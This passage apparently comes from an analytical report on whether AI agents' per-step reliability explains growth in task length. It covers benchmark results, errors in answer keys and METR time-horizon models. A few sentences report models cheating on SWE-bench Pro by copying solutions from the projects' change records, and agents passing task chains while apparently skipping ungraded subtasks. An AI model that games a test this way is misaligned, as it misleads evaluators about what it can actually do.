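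Sinha and colleagues found both effects. With a fully correct history, the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, but the accuracy of larger models fell less. Three models with more than 200 billion parameters (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and the largest Qwen3) were almost perfect at turn 100. However, planting mistakes in the history lowered the accuracy of all three, so their size did not prevent self-conditioning. The researchers suggest that self-conditioning results from training models to predict text, because another wrong total is a likely continuation of a long list of wrong totals.

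Qwen3 models with thinking switched on did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have trained them to produce a correct answer instead of a likely one. Alternatively, they may treat each turn as new because the software deletes their earlier reasoning from the context. Asking the ordinary Gemma3 models to reason step by step did not remove the effect. Asking models to recheck the previous total had mixed results, since the checks used up the context and sometimes contained mistakes. Deleting the older turns helped, but that works only because calculating the running sum requires nothing older than the last total.

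Qwen3-32B's early fall below 50% task accuracy must come from mistakes in runs that were clean until then, not from self-conditioning. A run stops counting toward task accuracy at its first mistake, and until then the model has no mistakes of its own to copy. Self-conditioning does lower the average accuracy per turn, because that average includes runs that have already gone wrong. A graph of the average therefore exaggerates how fast accuracy falls in a clean run. The three largest models' accuracy barely fell when the history was correct, so for them constant accuracy may be a fair assumption up to the first mistake.

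The effect matters more in tasks that can still succeed after a mistake. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and judged that about 20% of those on GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household chores in a text-based world) resembled self-conditioning. In one WebShop run, the agent kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results. But the researchers could not rewrite the history in these cases to test for the effect, and an agent may also repeat a mistake because it doesn't know what else to try.

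### How many steps fit in one answer

The researchers also measured how many words a model could handle in a single turn. They let it reason before answering and searched for the longest list of words it could sum correctly at least 80% of the time. The product rule converts each length into a per-step accuracy.

| Model | Steps at 80% success | Implied step accuracy | Implied errors |
|---|---|---|---|
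| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 99.99% | 1 in 9,750 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 99.95% | 1 in 1,940 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 99.94% | 1 in 1,720 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 99.81% | 1 in 540 |

GPT-5 handled lists five times as long as Claude 4 Sonnet did, but an ordinary short test would not show the gap in per-step accuracy between them (first two rows). On 1,000 single-step questions, GPT-5 would make 0.1 mistakes on average and Claude 4 Sonnet 0.5, and there is a better than even chance that both would score 100%. Showing the difference clearly would take about 20,000 questions, on which GPT-5 would make about 2 mistakes and Claude 4 Sonnet about 10.

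The conversion assumes that accuracy is the same on every step, which is the point in dispute. The researchers also checked only the final sum, so a model could have made a mistake in its reasoning and then corrected it. The implied accuracy is therefore the accuracy after any corrections. Because of the cost, they ran the leading models only 20 to 50 times each. If 16 of 20 attempts succeed, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 94%, so the fivefold gap is a rough figure.

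Models completed far more steps when they reasoned before answering. DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, answering directly, completed no more than six steps, while DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3, completed over 100. Training models to reason is therefore one way to extend the length of task they can complete. Another is splitting a task into tiny subtasks and voting on each, though voting barely helped on the running sum.

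Even in this exercise, a model's accuracy per step can depend on how the steps are divided into turns. For the same total number of steps, Qwen3-32B did worse with many short turns, while Gemma3-12B did best with either very short or very long ones.

Nobody appears to have published results from the same test for models released in 2026. The test may also become less informative over time, because a model can add a list of numbers in any order and could in theory learn to add them all at once. Sinha and colleagues therefore tried a second exercise, multiplying a chain of small matrices (grids of four numbers), which is harder to do in parallel. No model could reliably multiply even two matrices without reasoning, and reasoning again allowed much longer chains.

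### What gets worse as the task goes on

Accuracy can fall during a task because the model gets worse at the same kind of step or because the steps get harder. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, separated these two causes by scoring each part of a step separately. He ran Qwen3-8B, with thinking mode off, through a ledger of 400 records. For each record, the model had to write the record's number in the sequence, copy a code in capitals and add two integers. If the code had appeared before, the model had to report a duplicate instead of giving the code and sum.

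The model never lost count in 16,000 steps across two computers. Its accuracy at copying and adding stayed roughly level, though the data can't rule out an error rate that doubled. It clearly got worse only at recognizing duplicates, where its error rate rose from about 0.2% per step in the first half to 1.1% in the second.

Even that decline came largely from harder steps. When a code had last appeared 5 or 40 records earlier, the model missed it no more often late in the run than early on. It missed many more codes from 150 or 300 records back, but such distant repeats can't occur near the start. It also began to report new codes as duplicates. On one of the computers, it did this once in the first half of the run and 39 times in the second, when it had far more earlier codes to confuse them with. Serval points out that his design can't separate the effect of the number of codes from that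 of the length of the context.

The model had counted perfectly, but when Serval put a block of irrelevant text before each record, it lost count in all 20 runs on each computer. On one computer, 63% of its lines had the wrong number. The irrelevant text harmed copying and adding far less, if at all. A test on clean input could therefore give a very misleading estimate of how well an agent keeps count when its context also contains web pages and error messages.

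In another version, Serval added 10 to the model's count at one point. The model never corrected the error in any of the 20 runs. Each later step was correct, since the model kept adding one, but the task had failed. When each message began with a reminder of the true count, the model returned to it within two records. Similar reminders could help real agents, but only if their software can compute the right value itself.

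*Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) also traces most failures to errors in keeping track of state. A "driver" model worked through the calculation of an MD5 digest, a kind of fingerprint for a file, in 196 tool calls that each depended on earlier ones, while a "worker" did the arithmetic. Worker errors were rare and fairly random, so repeating the arithmetic and taking a vote could correct them. Most failed runs went wrong because the driver mixed up the order of four stored values or dropped or repeated a step, and that one error spoiled everything after it. One of these errors, a jump from 40 to 48 in the sequence, recurred at the same place, which would not happen if every step had the same chance of error.

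Independent errors do fit some tasks. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) studies certain difficult carries in long additions, which it calls close carries. It assumes that a model has the same independent chance of error at each close carry and makes no other errors, so each close carry is a step in the product rule. On problems with 15 close carries, the rule matched the mistakes of some models. The rule works there because it counts only the steps where the model is likely to make a mistake, and those steps are similar.

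### Chains of API tasks

*APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on work closer to what companies want from them. An API is an interface through which one program can get data from another or make it do something. Each task begins with a failed request. In one, a nightly data transfer has stopped because a login token expired. The agent must find out how to renew the token, fetch the latest reading and report it with its reference number.

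Researchers at Postman generated 13 simulated systems, 11 of which have a sequence of 20 subtasks. An agent can attempt one subtask alone or a chain of up to 20. In a chain, it starts at the beginning of the sequence and receives a single goal based on the last subtask, which may depend on the results of earlier ones. The researchers gave 19 models five attempts at every task.

GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of the single subtasks. By the product rule, it should complete about 35% of 20-subtask chains, but it completed 72.7%. That figure is uncertain because it comes from only eleven systems, but even the lower end of its 90% interval, 45.5%, is above the prediction. The gap also appears across all the models. Wan and colleagues excluded two systems in which no model ever completed the 20-subtask chain, then used each model's success rates on the separate subtasks to predict a pass rate of 41.4%. The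 observed rate was 74.4%. For chains of two subtasks, however, the predicted and observed rates were both about 84%.

Wan and colleagues attribute part of the gap to their own grading. The grader checks only the last subtask in a chain and any earlier ones it depends on. Most subtasks depend on few others, so an agent can pass without completing them all. Successful runs on 20-subtask chains took a median of only 14 tool calls, fewer than one per subtask, so many of them probably skipped some. Six subtasks with 94.9% accuracy on each would give a 73% success rate, almost exactly GPT-5.5's result. The product rule could therefore hold for GPT-5.5 if only about six of the 20 subtasks had to succeed.

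They also think an agent that copes with a system's early subtasks tends to cope with its later ones, so failures are concentrated in fewer runs. This is plausible, but we can't tell from the pass rates alone how much of the gap it explains, because skipped subtasks would have the same effect.

Two of the nine systems left after the exclusion accounted for 169 of the 219 failed runs. In the other seven, the models completed about 92% of 20-subtask chains, about the same as their 93% on single subtasks. In most of the failed runs in the two worst systems, the model did the work correctly but then returned a wrong or incomplete final answer. All the 20-subtask chains in a system end with the same subtask, so one awkward final subtask could make nearly every attempt fail. Wan and colleagues think length matters mainly because a longer chain is more likely to include something the agent can't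 handle.

Repeated attempts show that the leading models mostly fail the same tasks each time. Across all tasks, their rate of passing all five attempts was less than four percentage points below their average pass rate. If each attempt had an independent 88% chance of passing, a model would pass all five on only 53% of tasks. Chance plays a larger part for weaker models. GPT-5.4 mini passed 68.5% of attempts but passed all five on only 42.2% of tasks, still more than the 15% expected if attempts were independent.

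### Where longer agent runs go wrong

On open-ended web tasks, performance can fall much faster than the product rule predicts. For *Odysseys*, Jang, Koh and colleagues (2026) built 200 tasks, 90 of them from people's real browsing histories, and graded the difficulty of all 200 by the number of steps and websites involved. Claude Opus 4.6 fully completed 97.8% of the easy tasks, which have at most five steps, 71.7% of the medium ones, which typically have six to eight, and 11.0% of the hard ones. If 97.8% is the success rate for five steps, the product rule predicts 96.5% for eight steps and a fall to 11% only after about 500.

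Much of the shortfall had little to do with errors on individual steps. Jang and colleagues stopped every run after 100 actions, and Opus 4.6 hit that limit on 39% of tasks, often because it kept gathering information and never produced the required document. With a limit of 200 actions, it completed far more tasks. GPT-5.4 sometimes wrote a detailed, sensible plan and then stopped after a few actions. Neither model got past the first stage of tasks with many parallel parts. When planning a trip to all 30 Major League Baseball stadiums, for example, both got stuck collecting the schedules and never reached the travel plans.

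Wang, Bai and colleagues also found that success held steady or fell gently over the first few added subtasks, then dropped abruptly at a point that varied with the kind of work. Their agents had to make their own plans, so these drops may reflect failures of planning as well as execution.

The newest models still do worse on longer tasks. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) asks models to write code for simulated 3D worlds in which one event sets off the next. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored roughly a fifth as high on 13-stage tasks as on short ones. Its scores fell much less when it worked through Codex CLI, OpenAI's software for coding agents, so the decline depended partly on the harness and not only on the model. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026) tested 15 leading models on 77 long command-line tasks, and it also attributes part of the difficulty to keeping up productive work and turning partial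 solutions into finished ones.

In the failed multi-agent runs that Wang, Wen and colleagues examined, the mistake that led to the failure typically came less than a fifth of the way through. If accuracy mainly declined with length, such mistakes should tend to come late. The figure is biased towards early mistakes, because it records the first one that led to the failure, and a run can continue long after it has gone wrong. But better execution would often not have prevented the mistake. In 56 of the 95 runs, the fault lay in the plan, the instructions or the rule for when to stop, so an agent restarted from just before the mistake would probably have made it again.

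### Why the results differ

The three comparisons with the product rule look like this, taking 99% as the first-step accuracy of Qwen3-32B:

| Test | Success on the short version | Predicted for the long version | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running sum, Qwen3-32B | 99% on 1 step | 86% on 15 steps | below 50% |
| Web tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.8% on up to 5 steps | 96.5% on 8 steps | 71.7% |
| API chains, GPT-5.5 | 94.9% on 1 subtask | 35% on 20 subtasks | 72.7% |

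In the running sum, the model can't skip a word and gets no signal that an earlier total was wrong. Any decline in per-step accuracy therefore makes the final total less likely to be right, and the product rule, which assumes no decline, overestimates success. In the API chains, the simulated systems return error messages that explain what went wrong, the agent can try again, and it may not need every subtask. The rule underestimates success there because it counts risks that the agent can avoid or undo. The longer web tasks differ in kind from the short ones because they add websites to manage and documents to write, so accuracy on short tasks is a poor basis for predicting success on them.

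These results are compatible, but they don't support a general claim that accuracy holds up or that it doesn't. Carrying figures through a long set of accounts by hand resembles the running sum, while repairing a program that produces error messages is closer to the API chains. The models also differ. The sharpest decline comes from fairly small models that had to answer without reasoning, and nobody has shown that a leading model of 2026 would decline in the same way on the same exercise. The survey *The Horizon Gap* still treats it as an open question whether reliability on long tasks improves with scale.

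A modified version of APIFlow-Bench could largely settle whether accuracy per step falls over a long task. The researchers would grade all 20 subtasks and make each depend on the one before it, so that skipping any of them would make the chain fail. They would also shuffle equally difficult subtasks between chains, so that each appeared equally often at the beginning, middle and end. If agents then failed the same subtask more often at position 20 than at position 1, in runs with no earlier mistake, accuracy would really be falling with length.

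To have a good chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 95% to 90%, the researchers would need about 435 attempts at each position. If accuracy stayed at 95%, only 38% of runs would reach the twentieth subtask without a mistake, so they would have to start more than 1,100 runs. They could avoid most of that work by starting agents partway through with a prepared history, as Sinha and colleagues did. They could also plant mistakes in some of those histories to measure self-conditioning, and hide the error messages in others to see how much agents rely on those messages to recover.

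## Do high scores on short tests hide continuing progress?

Sinha and colleagues argue that progress can seem to have stopped on a short test while the tasks a model can complete keep getting longer. The horizon formula shows that this is possible. To find out whether it has happened, we need to know how well short tests measure small error rates. Short tests measure these rates poorly when scores are near the maximum, because there are few mistakes left to count and many answer keys contain errors.

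### Too few mistakes to count

If a model gets 10 of 1,000 questions wrong, and the questions are a random sample of their kind, its true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5% to 1.8%. Under the independent-step model, those rates correspond to horizons of 138 and 38 steps. On a test of this size, a model with a true accuracy of 99% would tie with or beat one with 99.5% about one time in eight.

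The next table shows how many questions each model would have to answer for a test to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between them, at the usual 5% significance level.

| True accuracies | Horizons at 50% | Questions for each model |
|---|---|---|
| 90% and 95% | 7 and 14 steps | 435 |
| 99% and 99.5% | 69 and 138 steps | 4,700 |
| 99.9% and 99.95% | 693 and 1,386 steps | 47,000 |

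Telling the two models apart takes fewer questions if both take the same test and tend to fail on the same questions. If the 99.5% model gets every question right that the 99% model does, about 1,600 questions are enough. But the number needed still grows as fast as the horizon does, so a test of fixed size will eventually be too small to tell models apart, even if they improve at a steady rate.

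Testing on long tasks reduces the number of correct answers researchers need for grading, but not the number of steps the models must carry out. On a 69-step task, the two models in the middle row would succeed 50% and 71% of the time. Detecting that difference takes about 87 runs, or 6,000 steps, per model, so researchers need only 87 correct final answers instead of 4,700.

### What a wrong answer key does

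Suppose 3% of a test's official answers are wrong, and a model loses the mark on those questions whatever it answers. Suppose also that a new version cuts the model's true error rate from 2% to 0.5%.

| | Old model | New model | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| True error rate | 2% | 0.5% | |
| True horizon at 50% | 34 steps | 138 steps | 4 times |
| Score on the test | 95.1% | 96.5% | |
| Horizon if the score is read as step accuracy | 14 steps | 20 steps | 1.4 times |

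Even a perfect model would score 97%, which would imply a horizon of 23 steps. Dividing the scores by 0.97 recovers the true accuracies, but only if the 3% figure is right. Someone who believed 2.5% of the answers were wrong would calculate a 1% error rate for the new model, double the true rate. Wrong answers distort the results much less on long tasks. If 3% of the 87 answers above were wrong, the success rates would fall from 50% and 71% to 48% and 69%, and the gap would still be obvious.

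High scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge test from 2020, seem to have hidden some continuing progress. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model that gives the right answers can't score much above 93%. Adjusted for this, the error rate fell by more than half, from 7.6% to 3.5%, while the unadjusted rate fell by only about a quarter. The faulty questions therefore hid some progress, but far less than the growth in time horizons would suggest, since the best models' horizon had already risen about tenfold by the end of 2024.

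### Benchmarks that researchers have checked

In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025), Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues cleaned samples from fifteen older benchmarks, most of them regarded as saturated. They gave the questions to several leading models and inspected every question on which at least one model's answer differed from the answer key. They corrected wrong answers in the key and removed questions that were ambiguous or made no sense, such as one that described ten cattle stalls at the start and twenty at the end. This method misses any faulty question on which all the models agree with the key, so they may have undercounted the faulty questions.

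On SVAMP, a set of arithmetic word problems, faulty questions caused 77% of the models' apparent errors. The average model made 18.8 errors on the 300 original questions and 4.3 on the 273 left after removing the faulty ones. If those results were step accuracies, they would imply horizons of 11 and 44 steps. Faulty questions caused 48% of the errors on GSM8K, another set of word problems, but 5% on MMLU's high-school mathematics questions.

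Even a cleaned test can be too small to measure a low error rate precisely. OpenAI's o1 in its strongest setting made no mistakes on the cleaned SVAMP questions, but a model with a true error rate of 1.1% would have about a 5% chance of doing the same. A perfect score on this test is therefore compatible with a horizon of only 63 steps. On the cleaned GSM8K, o1 made two mistakes and GPT-4o made seven, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

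SWE-bench Verified also contains flawed tasks. In each of its 500 tasks, a model must fix a bug in an open-source software project, and hidden tests check the fix. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently. Engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. For example, one test required a specific function name that the task description never mentioned.

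That makes about 82 flawed tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. If models always failed them and the rest were sound, the maximum score would be 83.6%. The best score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, which looks like slow progress. But under those assumptions, the failure rate on sound tasks would have fallen from about 10% to 3%, making this a good example of the illusion.

But models sometimes solved the flawed tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one of them its reasoning included details from the software's release notes. Every leading model in the audit could reproduce parts of some tasks or their solutions, presumably because it had seen them in training. If the model that scored 80.9% also solved 31 flawed tasks, it failed about 11% of the sound ones, no better than the 10% calculated for the earlier model. The same scores could therefore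 reflect either a threefold cut in errors or no progress.

OpenAI recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. Models that failed every broken task could score at most about 70%, but scores had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Some broken tasks have lenient tests that accept incomplete fixes, but human reviewers found this to be the main problem in only 9.4% of the benchmark, which isn't enough to explain the whole excess. Models may also have guessed some requirements that the tasks didn't state, and some models cheated. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models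 copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

Difficult tests can have even worse answer keys than easy ones because fewer people can check them. FrontierMath is a set of mathematics problems that typically take a specialist several hours or more. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that a new version in June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that every model's score went up, while the ranking stayed much the same.

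Claude Fable 5, the leader at the time, scored 88% on the hardest tier. That tier has only 41 private problems, so the model failed about five, and its true success rate could plausibly have been from 74% to 95%.

### Is a test question like a step?

These audits show that scores near a ceiling are a poor measure of error rates. The hidden error rate may not be the p in the horizon formula, though, because a benchmark question may contain several steps, such as four calculations in a word problem. A model's score may therefore be lower than its accuracy per step.

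The horizon grows at the same rate whether it is counted in problems or calculations. Halving the error rate per calculation also roughly halves the error rate per problem, so the horizon would double in either unit. Fogelson and colleagues make a similar argument about tokens, and suggest that a benchmark score reflects an underlying scale of "nines of reliability". On that scale, repeated tenfold cuts in a model's errors appear as steady progress. But changing the scale doesn't correct mistakes in the test itself. If 3% of the answer key is wrong, every model's score levels off at about one and a half nines.

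A short test is a worse guide to progress on long tasks when it leaves out the kinds of step an agent has to carry out. Answering a history question, for example, doesn't require reading an error message or remembering which files have changed. A model could therefore halve its errors on a history test without getting any further through a software project, or get much better at the project without raising its test score.

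The errors that remain may also be concentrated on a few kinds of question. Vendrow and colleagues asked models which of two events happened second, and three of the models named the first event more than 85% of the time. An earlier version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes rounded up answers that were already whole numbers. For example, it correctly calculated that a school trip needed exactly 737 buses, then answered 738. It made this mistake 20% of the time when the right answer was a prime number.

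Suppose a model always fails on 1% of the kinds of question in a test and never fails on the others. If a long job mixes all these kinds at random, the product rule still applies, and the model has a 50% chance of completing 69 steps. But if each job repeats a single kind of step, the model completes 99% of jobs of any length and fails the other 1% at the first step. Removing half of its weaknesses would then raise the success rate to 99.5%, but wouldn't affect the typical job, which the model already completes. A firm that only books buses would need to know whether the model fails at that task, and it couldn't learn this from the average score.

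### Harder tests did not show a slowdown

Scores on harder short tests kept rising, which suggests that short tests in general did not hide progress. SWE-bench Pro scores more than tripled in eight months, although copying may have inflated them. Lee reports that the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a broad set of difficult academic questions, rose from 13.4% in early 2025 to 44.7% about a year later.

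The Epoch Capabilities Index is a more systematic check. Epoch AI notes that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, and built the index to compare models over longer periods by combining scores from many tests. For each test it fits an S-shaped curve, which in its basic form is

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's general capability, b is the difficulty of the test and a determines how steep the curve is. Two models that both score 98% on an easy test may score 20% and 50% on a hard one, so the index uses the hard test to distinguish them.

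In data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI found that the best score on the index had risen by a steady 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024. Models without reasoning gained 6 points a year. Epoch AI's earlier report, *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), found strong evidence of acceleration in this index, a mathematics index and METR's time horizon, but none in a fourth measure, which used unusual machine-learning problems and allowed only five attempts and no outside tools. The researchers warn that the first three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where software can check answers and developers have focused their training.

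So part of the apparent plateau came from people still looking at tests that had become too easy. Those who followed harder tests could see rapid progress without measuring long tasks, which weakens the claim that only task length reveals progress.

However, the index is consistent with the arithmetic behind that claim. When θ is far above b, the formula makes the error rate approximately e^(−a(θ − b)), so each equal rise in θ divides the error rate by the same factor. A steady rise in the index would therefore mean that errors on an easy test were halving at regular intervals, which is the condition for steady doubling in the horizon formula. This result depends on the shape of the curve, which can't be confirmed so close to the top with a saturated test that has a faulty answer key.

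Success on harder questions also doesn't guarantee fewer mistakes on easy ones. Vendrow and colleagues found that o3-mini, then a new reasoning model, made 35 mistakes on one cleaned reading test, while the older GPT-4o made seven. They complain that the field abandons benchmarks once scores reach 90 to 95%, which gives developers no reason to remove the last few errors. A test that is useless for ranking the best models can still reveal mistakes that would ruin a long job, so it is reasonable to complain both that such tests no longer separate the best models and that the field drops them too early.

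### Connecting short tests to long tasks

Nobody appears to have measured both error rates this small and task length in the same series of models, using the same kinds of step. Researchers could take several thousand single steps from real agent jobs, check the answers by hand, and test three or four generations of one developer's models on those steps. Each model would attempt every step several times, to separate random errors from consistent ones. The researchers would then join the same steps into chains of 10 to 500, with each step depending on the one before, and run them with the same software and the same limit on reasoning.

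If accuracy per step explains task length, the measured horizon should double whenever the error rate on single steps halves. The 4,700 questions in the first table would be enough to test this for models with about 99% accuracy, but models with 99.9% accuracy would need ten times as many. If the horizon grew eightfold while the error rate halved, fewer mistakes per step would explain only a doubling. The remaining fourfold increase would need another explanation, such as better recovery from mistakes.

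## Does step reliability explain the growth in agents' task length?

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a 50% time horizon of 3.5 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 320 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. If every minute of human work contained the same number of steps and the independent-step model held, the step error rate would have fallen about 91-fold in less than three years.

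METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the post that announced its first results, suggested that agents often seem to struggle with stringing actions together more than they lack the skills or knowledge for single steps. But METR measures whether agents finish whole tasks, not how often they get a step right, and several other changes could also have produced the growth in task length.

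### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR's tasks mostly involve software and range from looking up a fact to training a classifier. Each has written instructions and a program that scores the result. METR recruits software engineers and times their attempts, typically about four per task, then averages the times of the successful ones. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) explain in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that METR uses the geometric mean, which is less distorted by a single very slow attempt than an ordinary average. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid timing, for instance because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's estimate instead.

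The agent then attempts each task several times without help. METR ignores how long the agent takes and records only whether it succeeds. It fits a logistic curve that relates the agent's chance of success, p, to the human time for the task, t:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

The fraction on the left is the odds of success. The number α reflects how capable the agent is, and β is how much the logarithm of the odds falls each time the task length doubles. At a 50% success rate the odds are even and their logarithm is zero, so the time horizon is the t at which log₂ t = α / β. At 80% the odds are 4 to 1 and their natural logarithm is about 1.39, so log₂ t = (α − 1.39) / β.

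The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 289 minutes at a 50% success rate and 27 minutes at 80% on METR's original tasks. These figures imply a β of about 0.41, so each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by a third. The odds are 4 to 1 on a 27-minute task, about 2.7 to 1 on a 54-minute task (a 73% success rate), and 1 to 1 on a 289-minute task.

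### The growth so far

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure with 170 tasks. The best model they tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a time horizon of 59 minutes, and the time horizons of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026 METR expanded the set to 228 tasks, raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31, and estimated that the doubling time since 2024 was 89 days. In February, Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that she guessed in January that the best model would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, when she was working at METR, she already considered her forecasts much too conservative.

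The recent values are very uncertain. Cotra gives a 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 of 5.3 to 66 hours, and the lower end nearly equals METR's estimate for Opus 4.5. METR needs tasks that a model fails as well as tasks it solves, and Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest. The human times for the longest tasks are also mostly guesses. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

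Kinniment and colleagues published METR's next update on 20 November 2026. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, says the update adds far longer and more open-ended tasks and finds that some capabilities are still improving exponentially. Models did worse on work that required judgment. For example, METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful.

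### A half-life for AI agents

Toby Ord turned METR's results into a simple version of the product rule. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute that a person would need for the task. Its success rate then falls exponentially with task length, like the number of atoms left in a radioactive sample, and its 50% time horizon, h, is its half-life:

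P(success) = 2^(−t/h)

Under this model, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. Ord uses the model to explain why an agent that can complete a day's work half the time has only a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

The formula converts each time horizon into a failure rate. The values below for GPT-4 and Opus 4.5 come from METR's January update, and the rounded values for the other models come from Lee.

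| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | Implied failure rate per human minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 18% |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | 1.7% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 0.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 0.1% |

These error rates are per minute of human work, not per step. If an agent takes ten steps for each minute of human work, GPT-4's 18% becomes about 2% per step and Opus 4.5's 0.2% becomes 0.02%. The improvement is 91-fold for any number of steps per minute, as long as both models take the same number.

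Ord preferred this model for two main reasons. It fitted the success rates reported by Kwa and colleagues about as well as METR's curve did, with one adjustable number instead of two. It also explained why time horizons at 50% and 80% had both doubled about every seven months, since halving the failure rate doubles every horizon. He thought the fit suggested that long tasks consist of many subtasks, all of which must succeed, and that agents were not very good at recovering from mistakes.

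The second reason is weak. Any change that makes an agent as good at two-hour tasks as it used to be at one-hour tasks, and likewise at every other length, will double both its 50% and 80% horizons. Better planning could have that effect. A good fit doesn't reveal the cause either. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) fitted both kinds of curve to AI models' results on a set of mathematical programming problems. The two curves gave closely matching rankings of the models, and the paper treats the horizons as summaries of the results, not as measurements of a mechanism.

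### The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons

Under Ord's model, which assumes a constant failure rate, an agent's 80% horizon should be ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or 0.32, of its 50% horizon. In METR's data, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. On the same tasks, Opus 4.5 had horizons of 27 and 289 minutes, a ratio of 0.09. Ord's model predicts an 80% horizon of about 93 minutes for Opus 4.5.

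That comparison isn't quite fair, because METR read both horizons off one curve fitted to tasks that range from seconds to many hours, rather than finding the 80% horizon from 27-minute tasks alone. The ratio between the horizons depends entirely on the curve's slope. A few unexpected successes on very long tasks can flatten the curve, which lengthens the 50% horizon and may shorten the 80% one, even if the agent is no worse at half-hour tasks.

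If an agent fails at a constant rate, doubling the length of a task cuts its odds of success by more than half. A logistic curve fitted to its results would therefore fall from odds of 4 to 1 to even odds in fewer than two doublings, so the ratio of the task length at 4-to-1 odds to the task length at even odds would be above 0.25. A constant failure rate could produce a ratio of 0.09 only through noise.

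Other models come closer to the constant-rate prediction. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) estimated slopes for many of them. On METR's original tasks, the slopes for OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 correspond to ratios of about 0.27 and 0.29, and 15 of 32 models were above the 0.25 line. On the expanded set, only one of 20 was. The constant-rate model therefore looked reasonable for about half the models on the tasks Ord was writing about, but for almost none on the newer tasks.

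The 80% horizon is also ambiguous. Among tasks that take people an hour, some are much harder for an AI system than others. Zhao cites Jonas Moss's finding that the 80% horizon changes by about a factor of ten depending on whether it refers to a randomly chosen task of a given length or a task of typical difficulty for its length.

### Do failure rates fall during a task?

In January 2026 Gus Hamilton fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying how long things last. It has one more adjustable number than Ord's:

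P(success) = exp(−(t/λ)^k)

Here λ sets the overall length of task an agent can do, and k describes how its failure rate changes as the task goes on. If k is 1, the rate is constant and the formula reduces to Ord's. The rate falls if k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1. Hamilton found that k was below 1 for every AI model, typically about 0.6. For the people who attempted METR's tasks, it was about 0.37.

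The next table compares these values for an agent, or a person, with a 50% horizon of one hour.

| Length of task | Constant rate | k = 0.6 (typical AI model) | k = 0.37 (people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 hours | 25% | 35% | 41% |
| 8 hours | 0.4% | 9% | 22% |

Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted the result in February. An extra adjustable number always improves the fit, he wrote, but he was convinced because k was significantly below 1 for every single model. He had already noticed the human pattern in his first paper. People succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half and still more than 20% of the time at twelve hours. (He wrote that a constant rate would predict 6.25% at twelve hours. Twelve hours is eight half-lives, so the prediction should be 0.4%, and people beat it by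 much more than he said.)

In Hamilton's fits, k barely changed as AI models improved. The growth in time horizons came from λ, and at any fixed k, a rise in λ cuts the failure rate by the same factor at every point in a task. Optimists would expect this pattern if developers had steadily made every step more reliable. However, the large gap between Opus 4.5's two horizons had led Ord to expect a low, human-like k, and Hamilton's fit gave it much the same k as other AI models. Ord suspects the mismatch is noise, because there is little data on any single model.

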